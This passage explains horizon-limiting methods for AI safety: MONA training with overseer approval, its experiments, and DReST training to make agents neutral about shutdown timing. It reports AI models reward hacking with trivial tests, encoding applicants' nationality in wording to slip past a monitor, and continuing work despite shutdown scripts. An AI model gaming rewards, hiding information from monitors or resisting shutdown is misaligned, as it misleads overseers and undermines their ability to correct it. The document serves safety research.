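The last two rows use the same reward and differ only in who is assumed to act afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that adding the value of an expert's policy gives an agent that earns at least as much as the expert. They conclude that a myopic agent can in principle match any other, because one-step planning with V* is optimal.

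### How MONA trains an agent

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the second term would be the agent's own expected future reward. Under MONA, a reward that the agent gets on step two never strengthens its choice on step one, so it gains nothing by using the first step to set up a hack on the second.

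Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with a causal diagram. At each step, the MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not those of later steps. It may therefore still try to mislead whoever approves the current step.

The approval can come from people, a written rule or a learned model, and it can be slow and expensive. The overseer could even commission a research project to assess one step, but it must not observe how the action turned out. A variant with a longer horizon adds up the immediate rewards for M steps before adding approval, so the designer can choose M to set the training between MONA and ordinary training.

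### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

In the experiments, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in their optimisation horizon. Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model earned a high measured reward but scored low on separate, high-quality tests. Across ten runs of each method, MONA got a lower measured reward but a better score on the separate tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, which they believe affected its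 learning in subtle ways.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor rarely caught it. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others.

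To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's stayed at about the best level possible without nationality. In one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its wording, so the monitor's penalty doesn't explain the hiding. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

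The third task applied value iteration with different horizons to the grid with the camera. With accurate approval, looking one step ahead produced the intended behaviour, while a long horizon led the agent to block the camera. Adding noise to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without reward hacking, even when the noise was large. This is encouraging, but in a real task the designer would have to find a suitable horizon without being able to recognise the hack.

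A fourth environment gave no clear result. The researchers expected two bidding agents to collude over a series of auctions under ordinary training but not under MONA. The agents tried many ways of colluding but settled on none, so MONA had no failure to prevent.

### When approval brings the problem back

One way to automate approval is to have a frozen copy of the model finish the task and score the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, the frozen copy responded to that tone, and the decisions depended on nationality again. This happened even though the agent was still optimising a single step, because the approval for that step now depended on the outcome.

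They rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, overseers approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves. This is restrictive, because people can recognise many good plans that they could not carry out. Letting the overseer predict how useful a step will be, without seeing what happens next, allows more plans, and they expect it to be the right choice most often. A prediction market could judge better, but its traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer plays out every action in the real environment and approves according to the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

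Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval in the grid with learned approval. Two classifiers estimated the probability of intended behaviour and of hacking, and the difference between them became the reward:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

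The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. The third is hard to interpret because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original runs took about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little opportunity to learn a hack. Heath also attributes the result to undertraining, and the result leaves open whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

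### What MONA costs

A MONA agent won't learn strategies that its overseer can't appreciate, including good ones. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer would not have approved it. In Go, rejecting such a move would only weaken the agent's play, since the reward is exactly right. When the reward may be wrong, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer can't tell which.

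In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and recommended better monitoring first, except for properties where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. Training an ordinary agent against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. They compared this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

### Making an agent neutral about how long it runs

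One worry about a reward is that it will lead the agent to make long-term plans to avoid being switched off. To discourage this, a designer could give the agent a deadline after which nothing counts toward its reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that there may be no deadline that is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. They instead train the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The agent should choose at random between a short and a long run, then do as well as it can within the chosen length.

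Their reward, called DReST, discounts lengths that the agent has already chosen often. The agent plays a series of runs in the same environment without being able to tell them apart. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m.

N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the current length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set here to 0.9. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run count as much as a perfect long one.

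Suppose a run can have one of two lengths and the agent always collects everything it can. If it chooses the longer length four times, the four factors are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, for a total of 3.70. If it picks a length at random each time, its expected total is 4.01. Over 64 runs, the number used in training, always choosing the longer length gives a total of 18.8, while choosing at random gives an expected total of 66.9.

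The agent must not be able to count the runs. If it could, it would get about 102 without any randomness, by taking 32 runs of one length and then 32 of the other. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring action can't randomise, so its designer would have to choose the length at random and then let it plan.

In the main test, an agent collected coins on a grid where pressing a button extended the run from four steps to eight. Ordinary agents almost always pressed it. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and collected 90% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, compared with 94% for ordinary agents. By a generous standard, the method also tolerates errors in m. When one length was worth up to ten times as much as the other, the agents still scored above 0.5 on a neutrality scale from 0 to 1, but an agent that picks the same length 89% of the time scores 0.5.

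A deployed agent that chose randomly between lengths might resist shutdown half the time, which a designer wouldn't want. In the real world, though, shutdown is uncertain, and an agent usually has to give something up to resist it. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to change the probability of shutdown, just as someone content to decide by a coin toss wouldn't pay to bias the coin. They call the argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

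*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models are neutral about when they are shut down. An online summary of the paper gives corrected results from October 2026, after the researchers found that the order of the answer options had partly driven the earlier ones. In a typical question, the model has a 65% chance of early shutdown, which scores 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown, which scores 9. It can give up 2 points in either case to change these probabilities to 25% and 75%. This would raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model would refuse.

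| Model | Pays after ordinary fine-tuning | Pays after DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% |

The training included no questions with probabilities, so the drop shows some generalisation. But every model still paid most of the time, so a designer couldn't rely on the drop. It was larger, at 17 to 27 percentage points, in a test where paying brought a smaller gain, though the researchers added this test after noticing the pattern in the first.

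Thorstad objects to how much neutral agents can lose. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, a neutral agent averages 50.5 and an ordinary agent gets 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, but the measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, but nobody has tested this.

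Whether limiting the horizon is worth its drawbacks depends on how hard it is to prevent resistance to shutdown by simpler means. Thorstad cites an experiment in which three of thirteen models kept working despite a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of trials. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 0% and 2% for two of them but only to 72% for the third. Later work eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to shut down. None of these tasks involved serious harm, so the results are weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it had a strong reason to resist.

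Neutrality also leaves the wrong reward in place, so the agent still pursues it within each run. According to a reply under *Towards shutdownable agents*, the method doesn't by itself stop an agent from creating other agents. The researchers intend neutrality as a second line of defence.

### Choosing a limit and testing it

The right limit depends on how the designer thinks the reward might be wrong:

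| Doubt about the reward | Suitable limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate for near results but not distant ones | A fixed search depth, with no leaf score from the same reward | Wasted resources |
| Several steps together could tamper with it | One-step optimisation with human approval | Good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand |
| A single action could exploit it | None; use smaller steps or block the action | Slower work, more supervision |
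| It could make staying switched on worthwhile | Neutrality about length | Long runs that the agent passes up |

A fixed search depth is easy to test. The designer adds a reward of a million just beyond the last step searched and checks that the plan stays the same, then moves the reward one step closer and checks that the plan changes. If the first check fails, the planner is probably getting information about later steps, perhaps from a value function trained on long-run returns. A planner that relies on a discount instead will fail the first check at almost any setting, because a large enough reward can still change the plan after discounting.

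The designer needs to test how a trained network behaves. They can build environments where the agent gains by giving up reward for some number of steps, and vary that number to find where it stops doing so. The loan experiment suggests also changing one fact that the agent shouldn't be using, to see whether its decisions change. The designer should also measure how often the agent completes the task, because Heath's agents never hacked but did almost nothing. To test a neutral agent, the designer can offer it chances to give something up for a later shutdown, with large and small gains and the options in random order.

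A horizon limit, like a tuned reward, needs retesting when the agent improves, because a limit of 20 steps prevents the takeover only while the takeover requires at least 20 steps.
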